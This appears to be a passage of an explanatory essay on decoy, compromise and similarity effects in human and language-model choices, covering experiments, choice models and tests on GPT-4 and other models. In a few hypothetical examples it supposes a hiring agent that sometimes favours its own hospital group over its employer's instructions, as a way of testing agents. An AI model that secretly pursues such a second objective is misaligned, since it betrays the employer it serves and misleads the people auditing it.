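The attraction effect can also occur when people see pictures instead of numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed people photographs of a large and a small bottle of olive oil, both full, and told them that larger bottles cost more. Some people also saw a decoy, a third bottle that was only partly full. When the decoy was large, the full large bottle's share of choices rose from 42.5 to 69.9 per cent. When it was small, the full small bottle's share rose from 57.5 to 80.1 per cent.

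These percentages leave out people who chose a decoy, but only 24 of the nearly 1,500 participants did. Even if all 24 had been in the group that saw the large decoy, about 66 per cent of that group would still have chosen the full large bottle.

Brendl and colleagues argue that a picture can produce the effect if it shows a quantity, such as the amount of oil in a bottle. When the pictures differed in qualities such as colour or shape, which have no natural scale from less to more, decoys made the target less popular. The distinction is useful but does not explain every result, since Frederick and colleagues found no effect with the shaded part of a wheel, which is also a visible quantity. Brendl and colleagues claim only that visible quantities make the effect more likely.

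### The arrangement of the options

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers arrange the options. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data, so they can't choose their analysis to suit the results.

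Hasan and colleagues asked participants to choose among apartments described by numbers or by graphs. They varied the order of the target, competitor and decoy, and whether each apartment was shown in a row or a column. The row or column layout matters because Cataldo and Cohen had earlier found an attraction effect when the layout made it easy to compare one attribute at a time, but not when it encouraged people to consider each option as a whole.

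Overall, Hasan and colleagues found a robust attraction effect. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on whether the layout used rows or columns. This is strong evidence that the effect is real in simple choices with two attributes, but it doesn't show that using numbers guarantees the effect. In 2023, Liu and Trueblood had found a weak repulsion effect when people chose among tasks whose length and difficulty were given as numbers.

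The order of the options can even reverse the shift. Hasan and colleagues describe an analysis by Evans and colleagues of experiments in which people judged which of three shapes was largest. In both orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy, the decoy made people less likely to choose the target. When the target and decoy were next to each other, the decoy made people more likely to choose the target in three of the four possible orders and had little effect in the other. Averaging all six orders gave a small attraction effect, despite the strong reversal in two of them.

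Brendl and colleagues used the same separation with olive oil, putting the competitor between the target and the decoy, but the decoy still helped the target rather than hurting it. Choosing what to buy may therefore differ from judging which shape is biggest.

Other findings with shapes are disputed. In 2018, Spektor and colleagues placed three rectangles in a triangle instead of a row and found that the decoy made people less likely to choose the target. Rath and colleagues repeated this with 68 participants in their analysis and found no effect on average. The target's mean relative share, its share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, was 0.500. A value of 0.5 means no effect because the decoys favoured each rectangle in turn.

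Rath and colleagues had already tested star-like shapes in the same triangular arrangement with 42 people and found an average of 0.537, a small but clear attraction effect. They attribute the difference to how obviously the decoy is worse than each main option. People judging area can see that a decoy rectangle is smaller than the target, but they can often see that it is smaller than the competitor too. With the stars, the decoy was clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. They therefore argue that researchers should compare the options in pairs before calling one a decoy.

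### Shops and websites

Online shops describe products with prices and ratings, much as the early questionnaires did, and this ought to favour a decoy effect. But customers see many more than three options, and they can leave without buying.

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, examined 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They selected 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper, the other had better ratings on the wine app Vivino, and customers bought the two about equally often. The records did not show what was on the shelves, so the researchers assumed each customer had chosen among all the wines bought at that shop that day.

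When one wine in the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, preference between the two shifted towards that wine by about 1 per cent. The shift was larger when the wine beat a larger proportion of the others.

The dataset is large enough to make this small shift easy to distinguish from chance, but the shift could still have other causes. Wines were not randomly assigned to shops, so local tastes could have affected both what a shop stocked and what its customers bought. The method also misses any wine that nobody bought that day, so it leaves out the purest decoys, which are options that nobody buys.

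Rafai and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on a flight-booking site that normally recommended the cheapest and the fastest flights at the top of its results. In another version, the site also recommended a decoy flight, which was worse than one of these two flights but not the other. For example, a decoy for the fastest flight was slower and more expensive than that flight, but faster than the cheapest one.

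The analysis covered 146,851 searches in which a suitable decoy existed. About 17 per cent of users clicked through to a seller at least once, whether or not the site recommended the decoy. When it did, about 2 per cent of users selected the target and about 2 per cent selected the competitor. Rafai and colleagues also looked at twelve subgroups, such as mobile users and people who faced expensive fares. Only people searching more than 28 days before departure significantly favoured the target, and one significant result in twelve could easily be due to chance.

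This does not contradict the wine study. The two flights' selection rates differed by 0.05 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 0.2. A shift from an even split to 51–49 would have produced a difference of less than 0.1 points, too small for the experiment to detect, while a shift to 60–40 would have produced an obvious difference of about 0.8 points. The experiment therefore rules out an effect as large as those common in questionnaires, at least for this kind of decoy. Every decoy was already in the list of results, so recommending it only made it more prominent.

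Kato and colleagues tested decoys on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans support artists through monthly subscriptions. They emailed 7,584 randomly chosen artists who offered two plans, suggesting that they add a third priced above the more expensive one but offering nothing extra. Another 994 artists received no email. The analysis kept the 3,952 artists who had sales. Among them, only 4.4 per cent of those emailed added a decoy, compared with 0.9 per cent of those not emailed.

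Few artists took the suggestion, so the researchers had to estimate the effect on those whom the email had persuaded. Their method essentially divides the difference in sales between the two groups by the small difference in how many artists added a decoy. The result was clearly positive only for artists in the middle half by previous sales. The article reports the gain as 5.7 per cent, but the estimate is 5.75 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that sales rose more than 300-fold.

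An estimate that large is implausible. The method also assumes that the email affected sales only through the decoy, but the email may have prompted some artists to promote their work more. Most of the estimated gain came from new supporters, whereas a decoy effect should mainly move people from the cheaper plan to the target. Among new customers, average spending on the two original plans rose in the middle group, but the increase was barely significant. This experiment is weak evidence that decoys work on real buyers.

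### Gaining on a rival without gaining overall

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, distinguishes an option's absolute share, which is its share of all choices, from its relative share, which compares it only with its original rival. The attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects changed absolute shares only weakly.

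An option's relative and absolute shares can move in opposite directions, as they did in one of the television experiments by Frederick and colleagues. About 4,000 web users took part, and roughly half saw picture quality as a number. Without the decoy, 29 per cent of this group chose the target and 71 per cent the competitor. With the decoy, 28 per cent chose the target, 56 per cent the competitor and 16 per cent the decoy. The target's relative share rose from 29 to 33 per cent, although its absolute share fell slightly.

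Only a rise in absolute share violates regularity. The target in this example gained relative to the competitor because the decoy took its choices mainly from the competitor, which violates IIA but not regularity. Frederick and colleagues suspected that people who chose the decoy were answering at random. After they adjusted for this, the target's share rose from 10 to 23 per cent. A fixed mixture of two objectives could produce the unadjusted pattern but not a rise in absolute share, so it matters whether a study measured relative or absolute share.

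Some experiments with people show a rise in absolute share. The $516 gamble's share of all choices doubled, and the share of the full large bottle of olive oil rose by more than 20 points even on the most cautious count. People can therefore violate regularity under favourable conditions, but most of the evidence for context effects is of a change in relative share. The wine study measured only relative share. The meta-analysis also found that nearly all studies had used one arrangement of attribute values, so the results may not hold for menus with other arrangements.

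Many recent experiments leave out the two-option menu and compare a menu that has a decoy for X with one that has a decoy for Y. They can still reveal a violation of regularity if the effect is large. Under regularity, X's share with its decoy can be no higher than its share on the two-option menu, and the same is true of Y. The two-option shares add up to 100 per cent, so regularity is violated if X's share with its decoy and Y's share with its decoy add up to more than that.

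In an experiment by Brendl and colleagues, people chose a seat for a debate between two speakers. The left seat got 60.2 per cent of the choices when the decoy was near it, and the right seat got 58.4 per cent when the decoy was on the right. These shares add up to 118.6 per cent, or to more than 111 per cent if the 12 people who chose a decoy are included. With only the two seats to choose from, the shares would add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of the decoys must have raised its target's absolute share.

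### Differences between people

Liew, Howe and Little pointed out in 2016 that a group average can hide opposite patterns in different people. If a decoy makes half the participants 10 points more likely to choose the target and the other half 10 points less likely, the average shift is zero even though the decoy affected everyone. An average gain of 5 points could come from a small gain in everyone or a large gain in a few people.

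In the wine study, customers who seldom bought wine showed a marked attraction effect, while frequent buyers showed little or none. Frequent buyers may already know what they like, or they may buy the same bottle out of habit. Rafai and colleagues cite other research in which the effect was stronger in younger people and in those who trusted their intuitions more.

People also differ in which context effects they show. Hasan and colleagues report that the attraction and compromise effects often occur together, while the similarity effect tends to be weaker when those two are stronger. A study that pools everyone's choices could therefore mix people who become more likely to choose the option most like the added one with people who become less likely to choose it.

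An average of zero can also occur when participants differ little. In the rectangle experiment by Rath and colleagues, the target's relative share had a standard deviation of 0.053 across participants. Each person made up to 144 choices, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.04. Most of the variation was therefore probably noise, and few participants can have shifted much in either direction.

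## How can a single objective produce these effects?

An agent that has exactly the same objective as its employer can still pick Y more often once Z has applied. It may judge the candidates against one another instead of on a fixed scale, overlook some of them, or learn something about the job from the list of applicants. Psychologists and economists have modelled each possibility, mostly for human decision-makers.

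### Comparisons between candidates

Rath and colleagues describe the simplest model, which needs no values. An agent compares the options two at a time, gives a point to the winner of each comparison and picks the option with the most points. X has 6 years of clinical decision-making and 3 of patient care, Y has 3 and 6, and Z has 2 and 5. X and Y tie, and Y beats Z, so the result depends on how X compares with Z. If the agent can't easily trade one skill against the other, it treats X and Z as a tie, and Y wins by one point to none. If it adds up the years, X beats Z by 9 to 7, so X and Y get a point each and Z makes no difference.

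The attraction effect should therefore be stronger when the attributes are hard to add together. A 2024 model by Hayes and colleagues, summarised by Rath and colleagues, similarly predicts that context effects are robust when the attributes have scales that people can't directly compare, and weaker when they share a scale. The effects would be weaker, for example, when the attributes are two skills both measured in years.

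The agent may also compare some pairs of options more often than others. Suppose it compares Y with Z three times for every time it compares X with Z. Even if it adds up the years, it gives Y three points and X only one. List order could have this effect if the agent mostly compares neighbouring options. A 2022 model by Trueblood and colleagues also allows the reverse, in which the target loses because the chooser attends mostly to options that differ from each other.

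Alternatively, the agent may score each candidate but rescale each skill to fit the menu. A three-year lead then looks larger when the candidates are at most three years apart than when they are ten years apart. Suppose the employer gives clinical decision-making a weight of 0.55 and patient care a weight of 0.45. For each skill, the agent measures how far a candidate is above the lowest on the menu, as a fraction of the range.

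| Menu | Clinical range | Care range | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 0.55 × 3/3 = 0.55 | 0.45 × 3/3 = 0.45 |
| X, Y and Z | 2 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 0.55 × 4/4 = 0.55 | 0.55 × 1/4 + 0.45 × 3/3 = 0.59 |

The agent hires X from the short menu and Y from the long one, although the weights haven't changed. Z has one year less clinical experience than Y, so adding Z widens the clinical range from three years to four, and X's three-year lead over Y now covers only three-quarters of it. Y's lead in patient care still covers the whole patient-care range. Z scores 0.30 and never gets the job.

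This rule is too crude to be realistic. With only two candidates, any lead fills its whole range, so a one-month lead counts as much as a twenty-year lead. But its predictions differ from those of counting points. A candidate with 3 years of clinical experience and 5 of patient care is also worse than Y, but would not change either range. Adding this candidate would therefore have no effect under range rescaling, while under point counting Y would still earn a point for beating them.

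Range rescaling alone doesn't produce the compromise effect. Suppose the two skills have equal weight and the newcomer has 9 years of clinical experience and none of patient care, which puts X in the middle. Range rescaling then gives all three candidates the same score. X scores highest if each extra year counts for less than the one before. For instance, the agent could take the square root of a candidate's years above the lowest on the menu for each skill, then add the two results. Before the newcomer applies, X and Y tie at √3. Afterwards, X is three years above the lowest on both skills and scores √3 + √3, or about 3.5, while the other two each score √6, or about 2.4.

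*Extending Compromise Effect Models* proposes one model based on diminishing sensitivity and another based on loss aversion, in which shortfalls count for more than leads of the same size. Both are "as-if" models, meant to predict choices without describing how people reach them. A good fit to an agent's choices would therefore show that a single objective can account for them, but not that the agent performs the model's calculations.

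### Evidence that builds up over time

Some psychological models are meant to describe the process. In decision field theory, which Roe and colleagues extended to several options and attributes in 2001, the chooser attends to one attribute at a time. While it attends to patient care, a candidate's running total rises if they have more patient care than the average of the others and falls if they have less. Attention then moves to another attribute, the old totals fade a little, and this repeats until one candidate's total reaches a threshold.

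The attraction effect comes from a further step, in which similar options inhibit each other. At each moment, the model subtracts a fraction of Z's total from Y's. Z is 2.5 years below the average of X and Y in clinical experience and only half a year above it in patient care, so Z's total tends to be negative, and subtracting a fraction of it raises Y's total. If Z's total is −2 and the fraction is a tenth, Y gains 0.2. X differs more from Z, so this step helps X less.

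The similarity effect occurs because the agent's attention shifts between clinical skill and patient care. If W, the copy of Y, joins the menu instead of Z, the agent's preference for both Y and W rises whenever it attends to patient care, and the two split the runs that end in their favor. X wins the runs in which attention has mostly stayed on clinical skill, and keeps about half of all choices. A fixed mixture of two objectives would produce the same shares, but this agent has only one employer, who asked for both skills.

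In the linear ballistic accumulator, each option's total rises at a constant speed instead of wandering, and the first to reach the threshold wins. Choices vary because the starting points and speeds vary from run to run. In 2014, Trueblood and colleagues published a version for options with several attributes. Its speeds come from comparisons between pairs of options, and comparisons between close values count for more. Y is close to Z and better on both skills, so adding Z speeds Y up without any inhibition.

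Both models can produce all three context effects, so it is hard to choose between them using the usual menus. In simulations, *Where are the context effects?* found that the models make very different predictions when the attribute values are arranged differently. It is also unclear what would correspond to this race in a language model that states its choice in the first word of its answer.

Attention may also depend on what the menu reminds the chooser of. In a theory by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), people match the current problem to a category of problems they have solved before, and the category determines which features they attend to. An irrelevant change can move the problem into another category. For example, adding a third applicant who worked in a hospice might lead the agent to treat the vacancy as a hospice job and give more weight to patient care.

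### One ranking, some options overlooked

In limited-attention models, the chooser's ranking stays fixed while the set of options it notices can change. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume that the chooser picks the best option it notices, and that removing an option it hadn't noticed does not change which others it notices. An agent that reads only the first ten search results satisfies the second assumption. If the fourteenth result disappears, the agent still reads the same ten, but if the third disappears, it now reads the eleventh.

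Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent always hires X from the short menu and always hires Y once Z has applied. If it hadn't noticed Z, it would have considered the same candidates with or without Z and made the same hire. So it must have noticed Z, and because it still hired Y, it must rank Y above Z. But this doesn't show how it ranks X and Y. The agent may prefer Y but overlook Y until Z applies, or it may prefer X but overlook X once Z applies.

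Stronger assumptions about attention can settle whether the agent prefers X or Y, but different assumptions give opposite answers. If, as Kops and Tsakas assume, an option noticed on a short menu is also noticed on a longer one, the agent must prefer Y, because it still noticed X when it hired Y. Lleras and colleagues, whose work Masatlioglu and colleagues discuss, assume that an option noticed on a long menu is also noticed on a shorter one. Under this assumption, the agent noticed Y on the short menu but hired X, so it must prefer X.

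A chooser may prefer x to y even if she never picks x while y is available. In an example from *Revealed Attention*, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. The shop puts y and z there whenever it has them, and x is too bulky to fit beside y. When x, y, z and t are all in stock, the shopper buys z. When y sells out, x takes its place and she buys x. When z sells out too, t replaces it and she buys t. Her first switch shows that she prefers z to y, and her second shows that she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y, although she would buy y if those were the only two in stock.

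Perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing under these assumptions, because the chooser may have considered every option each time or noticed only the one it picked. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest using other evidence of attention, such as eye-tracking or the records of online shops. For a hiring agent, a log of which CVs it opened might serve the same purpose, though the agent may open a CV without using its contents.

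An agent's attention may also vary between runs of the same request. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) assign a probability to each set of options the chooser might notice. Their only condition on these probabilities is that when an option is removed, the chooser is at least as likely as before to notice exactly any given set of the remaining options. They prove that if adding option B makes the chooser more likely to pick option A, the chooser must prefer A to B.

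When Z applies and Y rises from 0.50 to 0.60, this result shows that the agent prefers Y to Z, as an employer would hope. But it still doesn't rank X and Y, because either order can produce the same figures:

| Menu | If the agent ranks Y first, then X, then Z | If the agent ranks X first, then Y, then Z |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | notices both 50%, only X 50% | notices both 50%, only Y 50% |
| X, Y and Z | notices all three 60%, X and Z 36%, only Z 4% | notices all three 36%, Y and Z 60%, only Z 4% |

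With either ranking, the agent hires X and Y equally often from the short menu. From the long menu, it hires Y 60 per cent of the time, X 36 per cent and Z 4 per cent. It hires Z only when it notices nobody else.

An analyst can learn more by assuming that, when there are only two candidates, the agent notices both at least half as often as it notices either one alone. Under that assumption, if the agent picks one candidate more than twice as often as the other, it prefers that candidate, but an even split still doesn't show which one it prefers.

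Making too specific an assumption about attention can be worse than making none. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a shopper whose favourite product is c, but who uses several search engines and devices that often don't show it. A popular model of attention, which gives every possible set of noticed products a fixed weight, fits her choices perfectly but ranks c last. The random attention model supports only the conclusion that she prefers a to b, which is correct.

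Some choices would refute the random attention model. Suppose the agent always picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in pairs, but sometimes hires each of them from the full menu. No single ranking with this kind of attention could produce those choices. But the model fits any choice probabilities that satisfy regularity, including those produced by a fixed mixture of two objectives. The agent that sometimes favoured its own hospital group could therefore look like an agent with one ranking and random attention. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, let both attention and preferences vary. They keep the model testable by requiring the same mix of preferences on every menu.

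Violations of IIA can also be evidence about perception. In *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model* (Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid, 2014), the chooser perceives some options before others, and the analyst infers this order from how the choices depart from IIA. Once the analyst corrects for the order, the choices must obey the Luce rule with a single set of values. The model can explain the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. Suleymanov's method uses the same kind of departure to estimate how often an agent disobeys.

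### Information in the menu

The agent can also have a good reason to switch. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when the choice is salmon or steak. When the waiter adds that there are also frog legs, the diner orders steak. He doesn't want frog legs, but he reasons that a restaurant that serves them probably has a chef who can cook a good steak.

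In *Rational inference of relative preferences*, Srivastava and Schrater assign numbers to this example. From past meals, the diner gives salmon a desirability of 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in good ones. Before he hears about the frog legs, he assumes the restaurant is cheap and chooses salmon. If the frog legs persuade him that the restaurant has a 75 per cent chance of being good, salmon's desirability falls to 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4, and steak's rises to 0.6. He should switch to steak whenever he thinks the restaurant is more likely to be good than cheap.

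Similar reasoning can explain why people choose the middle option. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* credits Wernerfelt (1995) with explaining this choice as rational inference. Suppose a shopper knows that her tastes are about average but can't tell how good a camera she needs. If the shop has a £100 camera and a £200 camera, she can't tell which is meant for people like her. If it also has a £300 camera, the £200 one is a sensible guess, provided the shop's range reflects what people generally want.

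Sellers can exploit buyers who learn from menus. Emir Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows how a firm may introduce a premium loss leader, an expensive product of unnecessarily high quality, to increase demand for its other products. An agent that learned from menus this way could serve its principal faithfully and still be easy for a seller to steer.

Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured how much of the human effect such reasoning could explain. They asked people to place the available products on a scale from low price and quality to high, then used the answers to predict how large the context effect would be if inference were its only cause. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories. These figures apply only to the products they used,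 and other causes could explain the rest.

A choice can also depend on the menu even when the chooser learns nothing from it. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his example, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken it if there had been another. The guest learns nothing about apples from the second one, but its presence means that taking the first is no longer rude.

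An agent's instructions can have the same effect. Suppose a company asks its travel agent for the most comfortable flight but tells it never to book the most expensive one. If the choice is between a £200 flight and a more comfortable £300 flight, the agent books the £200 one. Once a £400 flight is also on offer, it books the £300 one. The company's rule explains the change, but an auditor who saw only the bookings would see a preference reverse.

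One response is that the options themselves have changed, so "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options. Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that theorists have no systematic way to decide when an option stays the same across menus, and have relied on intuition. If every change of menu can create new options, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, so the auditor has to say in advance which differences between menus count as changing an option.

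### Showing every option first

If a shift comes from what the chooser learns from the menu, it should disappear when the chooser already has that information. An online discussion, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, explores this with three bets. Bet A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2. Bet B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1. Someone who can't factorise the number might put the chance at just under a quarter. That makes B worth less than £7.50, so they should take A.

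Then bet C is added, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. C is worse than B, because B pays more and is certain to win if C does. But C also suggests the factors, and anyone who multiplies them will find that B wins. C has the structure of a decoy, but adding it makes B the best choice because it provides this information.

One reply in the discussion points out that after seeing C, this person would also choose B from A and B alone. Their preferences satisfy IIA at any given moment, and only their knowledge has changed. The original author answers that any real offer of a menu gives away information. The two sides nearly agree on a weaker condition, that the choice between A and B shouldn't depend on whether C is available, provided the chooser has already considered all three.

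This suggests a test for the hiring agent. On every run, the researcher shows it all three files and then tells it which candidates are available. All three are available in half the runs, and only X and Y in the other half. If Z changed the agent's choices only by revealing something about the job, the ratio of X choices to Y choices should now be the same in both halves.

A stable ratio wouldn't prove that the agent had learned anything, though. Z's file is in view on every run, so it could also widen the range of clinical experience or draw attention to Y each time. Phantom decoys affect people similarly. Further runs that never mention Z would show whether seeing Z matters, but not why it does.

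The test is more useful for finding shifts that depend on whether the agent can pick the extra option. One example is the agent that followed its employer on half its runs and favoured its own hospital group on the rest. If it sees Q's file but can't hire Q, it still splits evenly between X and Y. If it can hire Q, it chooses X more often than Y, as before, because this shift comes from the runs on which it now hires Q.

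But a shift that survives the test does not prove that the agent has a second objective. An agent whose attention moves between skills would still split its choices between Y and W whenever it could hire both, and the travel agent would still follow the rule about the most expensive flight available. The announcement can also give the agent information, because an agent told that Z has withdrawn may wonder what Z discovered about the job. The researcher could avoid this by telling the agent that a random draw decides who is available.

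## Do language models show decoy and compromise effects?

Language models from several developers have chosen an option more often after researchers added a worse version of it, though not in every test. There is less evidence for a compromise effect. The best-documented experiments on decoy and compromise effects used models from 2024 or earlier, and similar tests on 2026 models are hard to find.

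### Decoys in hiring, shopping and medical reading

Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment covered six jobs: nurse, welder, software developer, mechanical engineer, social psychologist and house cleaner. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between a target and a competitor, with and without a decoy. The researchers averaged the results over every candidate order and measured the target's absolute share, so any gain from adding the decoy would violate regularity.

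With the decoy present, the target's share rose in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4, whose gains were larger on average. A fixed mixture of two objectives could not have produced these gains.

The mechanical engineer was the exception. GPT-4 showed no clear effect when the target had a PhD and the decoy a master's degree, but the target gained when the decoy also had a PhD. The researchers then tried every combination of qualifications for the added candidate. Candidates worse than the target but not the competitor generally helped the target, and those worse than the competitor but not the target generally hurt it. Candidates worse than both made little difference, as in experiments with people. A wider range of candidates worked as decoys on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

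Some of the added candidates were phantoms, who were better than the target but lacked the work permit the job required. Adding them often helped the target too, though less consistently.

Valkanova and Yordanov added a full explanation of the decoy effect to the prompt, with a worked example and advice to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any who were worse than another. On average, this did not significantly change the effect in either model. With GPT-4, the explanation reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for other jobs. Rewording the recruiter's role did not reliably reduce the effect either.

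The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not compare the candidates in writing before choosing. An agent that reasons first might respond differently to the same decoy.

GPT-4 also responded to decoys when choosing products. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) described frying pans, phones, cars and homes by price and quality rating. In one example, the options are a $130 phone rated 40 and a $350 phone rated 60, and the decoy is a $438 phone also rated 60. When the decoy was a worse version of the more expensive of the two products, GPT-4 chose that product 38 percentage points more often. This is larger than most of the gains in questionnaires with people. When the decoy was a worse version of the cheaper product, the gain was 5 points and could have been due to chance.

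An experiment with newly written product descriptions did not find a decoy effect in a language model. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to respond as that person would. The 501 participants and their "digital twins" then chose among printers, televisions and phone plans, with and without a decoy. The decoy made people significantly more likely to choose the target. The twins, if anything, chose the target slightly less often when the decoy was present. Overall, they chose it far more often than people did, which left less room for a decoy to increase its share.

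Decoys may affect judgements as well as choices. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked 540 people and nine language models to rate, on a five-point scale, the credibility of articles about three Covid treatments. The target article contained misinformation supported by convincing details. Some raters saw it next to an article with more obvious misinformation, while others saw it next to an unrelated article.

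GPT-4o gave the target a higher average rating with the decoy than without it on all three topics (3.51 vs. 3.02, 3.27 vs. 2.88 and 3.62 vs. 3.29). In these sessions, the model rated articles from four searches in a row and could see its earlier ratings. When it rated the articles from each search in a separate session, the gains were smaller, and only one was statistically significant. The human participants' average ratings barely changed, although the decoy seemed to matter in a few subgroups, such as people who opened the decoy before the target on one topic.

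The decoy replaced another article instead of joining the list, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-4o's shift was a decoy effect. The change could have come from removing the original article or from adding the decoy. On hydroxychloroquine, GPT-4o rated the decoy 3.57 and the target 3.27, so the target can't have gained by looking more credible than the decoy. The results also varied between models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated one of the targets half a point lower when the decoy was present.

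### Middle options

Valkanova and Yordanov found strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. In the nursing example, adding a candidate with 1 year of clinical decision-making and 8 years of patient care makes Y the middle option. Adding candidates like this raised the target's share of all GPT-4's choices, a stronger effect than Simonson had predicted for people.

The target also lost a lot of its share when the newcomer was the most balanced of the three options. This fits a preference for the middle, but it is weaker evidence, because an attractive newcomer would take some of the target's share even if the agent followed the Luce rule.

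The same problem affects the digital twins. Peng and colleagues report a significant reversed compromise effect, because the twins chose the target less often when an added extreme option made it the middle one. But they counted the target's absolute share, which can fall just because some choices go to the added option, so the drop might have nothing to do with the target being in the middle.

People showed no compromise effect on this measure either, although those who took longer over their choices did.

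Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, report more uniform results. They tested several GPT models and found attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects. An added option produced each effect at somewhat different positions than it does in people. Context also affected the models when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a decision, so an agent that only advises an employer could pass the effect on. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the effects matter.

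### Similar options and longer lists

The clearest 2026 test of how adding an option affects a model's choices used similar options, not inferior or extreme ones. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses and materials before making almost 300,000 calls to the model.

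Jev sorted messages, such as requests to a bank, by what the writer wanted, and news stories by topic. Each question began with two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that Jev found most plausible. The researchers then added a third label and checked whether the relative odds of the first two changed. They focused on the 647 questions where Jev had given both original labels a probability of at least 5 per cent.

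Every kind of added label changed the odds, even an unrelated one that received no more than 0.1 per cent of the probability. After the researchers subtracted random variation between identical calls, the typical shift multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2 to 1.7. This was often too small to change the answer. Across all the banking questions, Jev's top choice changed in about 5 or 6 per cent of cases, or 15 per cent when the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

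The direction of the shift depended on similarity. A label resembling the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, which improved the odds of the correct one by about 10 per cent. A paraphrase had a larger effect, much like W, the copy of candidate Y. Under the Luce rule, the paraphrase would have drawn heavily on the correct answer too. If Jev had treated the two wordings as interchangeable, they would have split the wrong answer's share evenly. The result was in between:

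| Average probability | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.34 | none |
| After, under the Luce rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After, with an even split | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| After, Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev showed a similarity effect but not an attraction effect. However, none of the added labels was an inferior version of an existing one, as Z is of Y, so Jev might still respond to such a decoy.

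These results are a reason to be careful about treating violations of IIA as evidence of a second objective, since it is hard to think of an aim that would make Jev favour one wording of a bank customer's request over another.

Longer lists changed the odds more. With 255 labels, most of them unrelated to the question, the odds typically shifted by a factor of about 2.8, and accuracy across all questions fell from 85 to 81 per cent. Adding unrelated questions to the same call made almost no difference, so the shifts did not come simply from giving Jev more text.

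Rajput and colleagues could remove the effect by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but Jev then chose the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. A second model, Kev-4B, scored each label independently, and adding a label hardly changed its odds. A third, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, had the whole list in its prompt, and adding one label typically changed its odds by a factor of two or three.

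Removing an option can have similar effects. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this problem in language models answering the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about people's beliefs. To illustrate, a model asked about the importance of family might give "very important" a probability of 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. If "not at all important" were removed, these might become 75 and 15 per cent. The odds between the two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, even though the model had given the removed answer very little probability.

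### The same products, a different reason to buy

A language model may also change its choice when the menu stays the same. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov always offered a standard version of a product and a better, more expensive one. They varied the circumstances in which the user was buying, so their results are not direct evidence about decoys or IIA.

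The researchers started with 100 products, from chefs' knives to greeting cards, and wrote five versions of each at rising levels of price and quality. Some requests said only that the user needed the product. Others added a cue from one of five pairs, each with one cue that suggested buying for pleasure and one that suggested buying for a practical purpose. For example, the user had just earned a small reward and felt like a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase for no special reason. Varying the price or quality of the premium product brought the total to about 140,000 questions.

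All 12 models chose the premium product more often with a pleasure cue than with a practical one, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The treat cue had the largest effect, increasing premium choices by 248 per cent over its practical counterpart. Paying with a gift card instead of from a current account had the smallest, at 36 per cent. Without any cue, the models' choices were much closer to those they made with a pleasure cue, so most of the gap came from practical cues making the models choose the standard product more often.

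People make similar shifts, which the theory by Bordalo and colleagues attributes to attention. A shopper who thinks of jam as a treat pays more attention to its quality and less to its price. To test whether this explanation also fits the models, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each model's choices responded to changes in price and quality under each cue. They could do this for ten of the models, which gave 50 combinations of model and cue.

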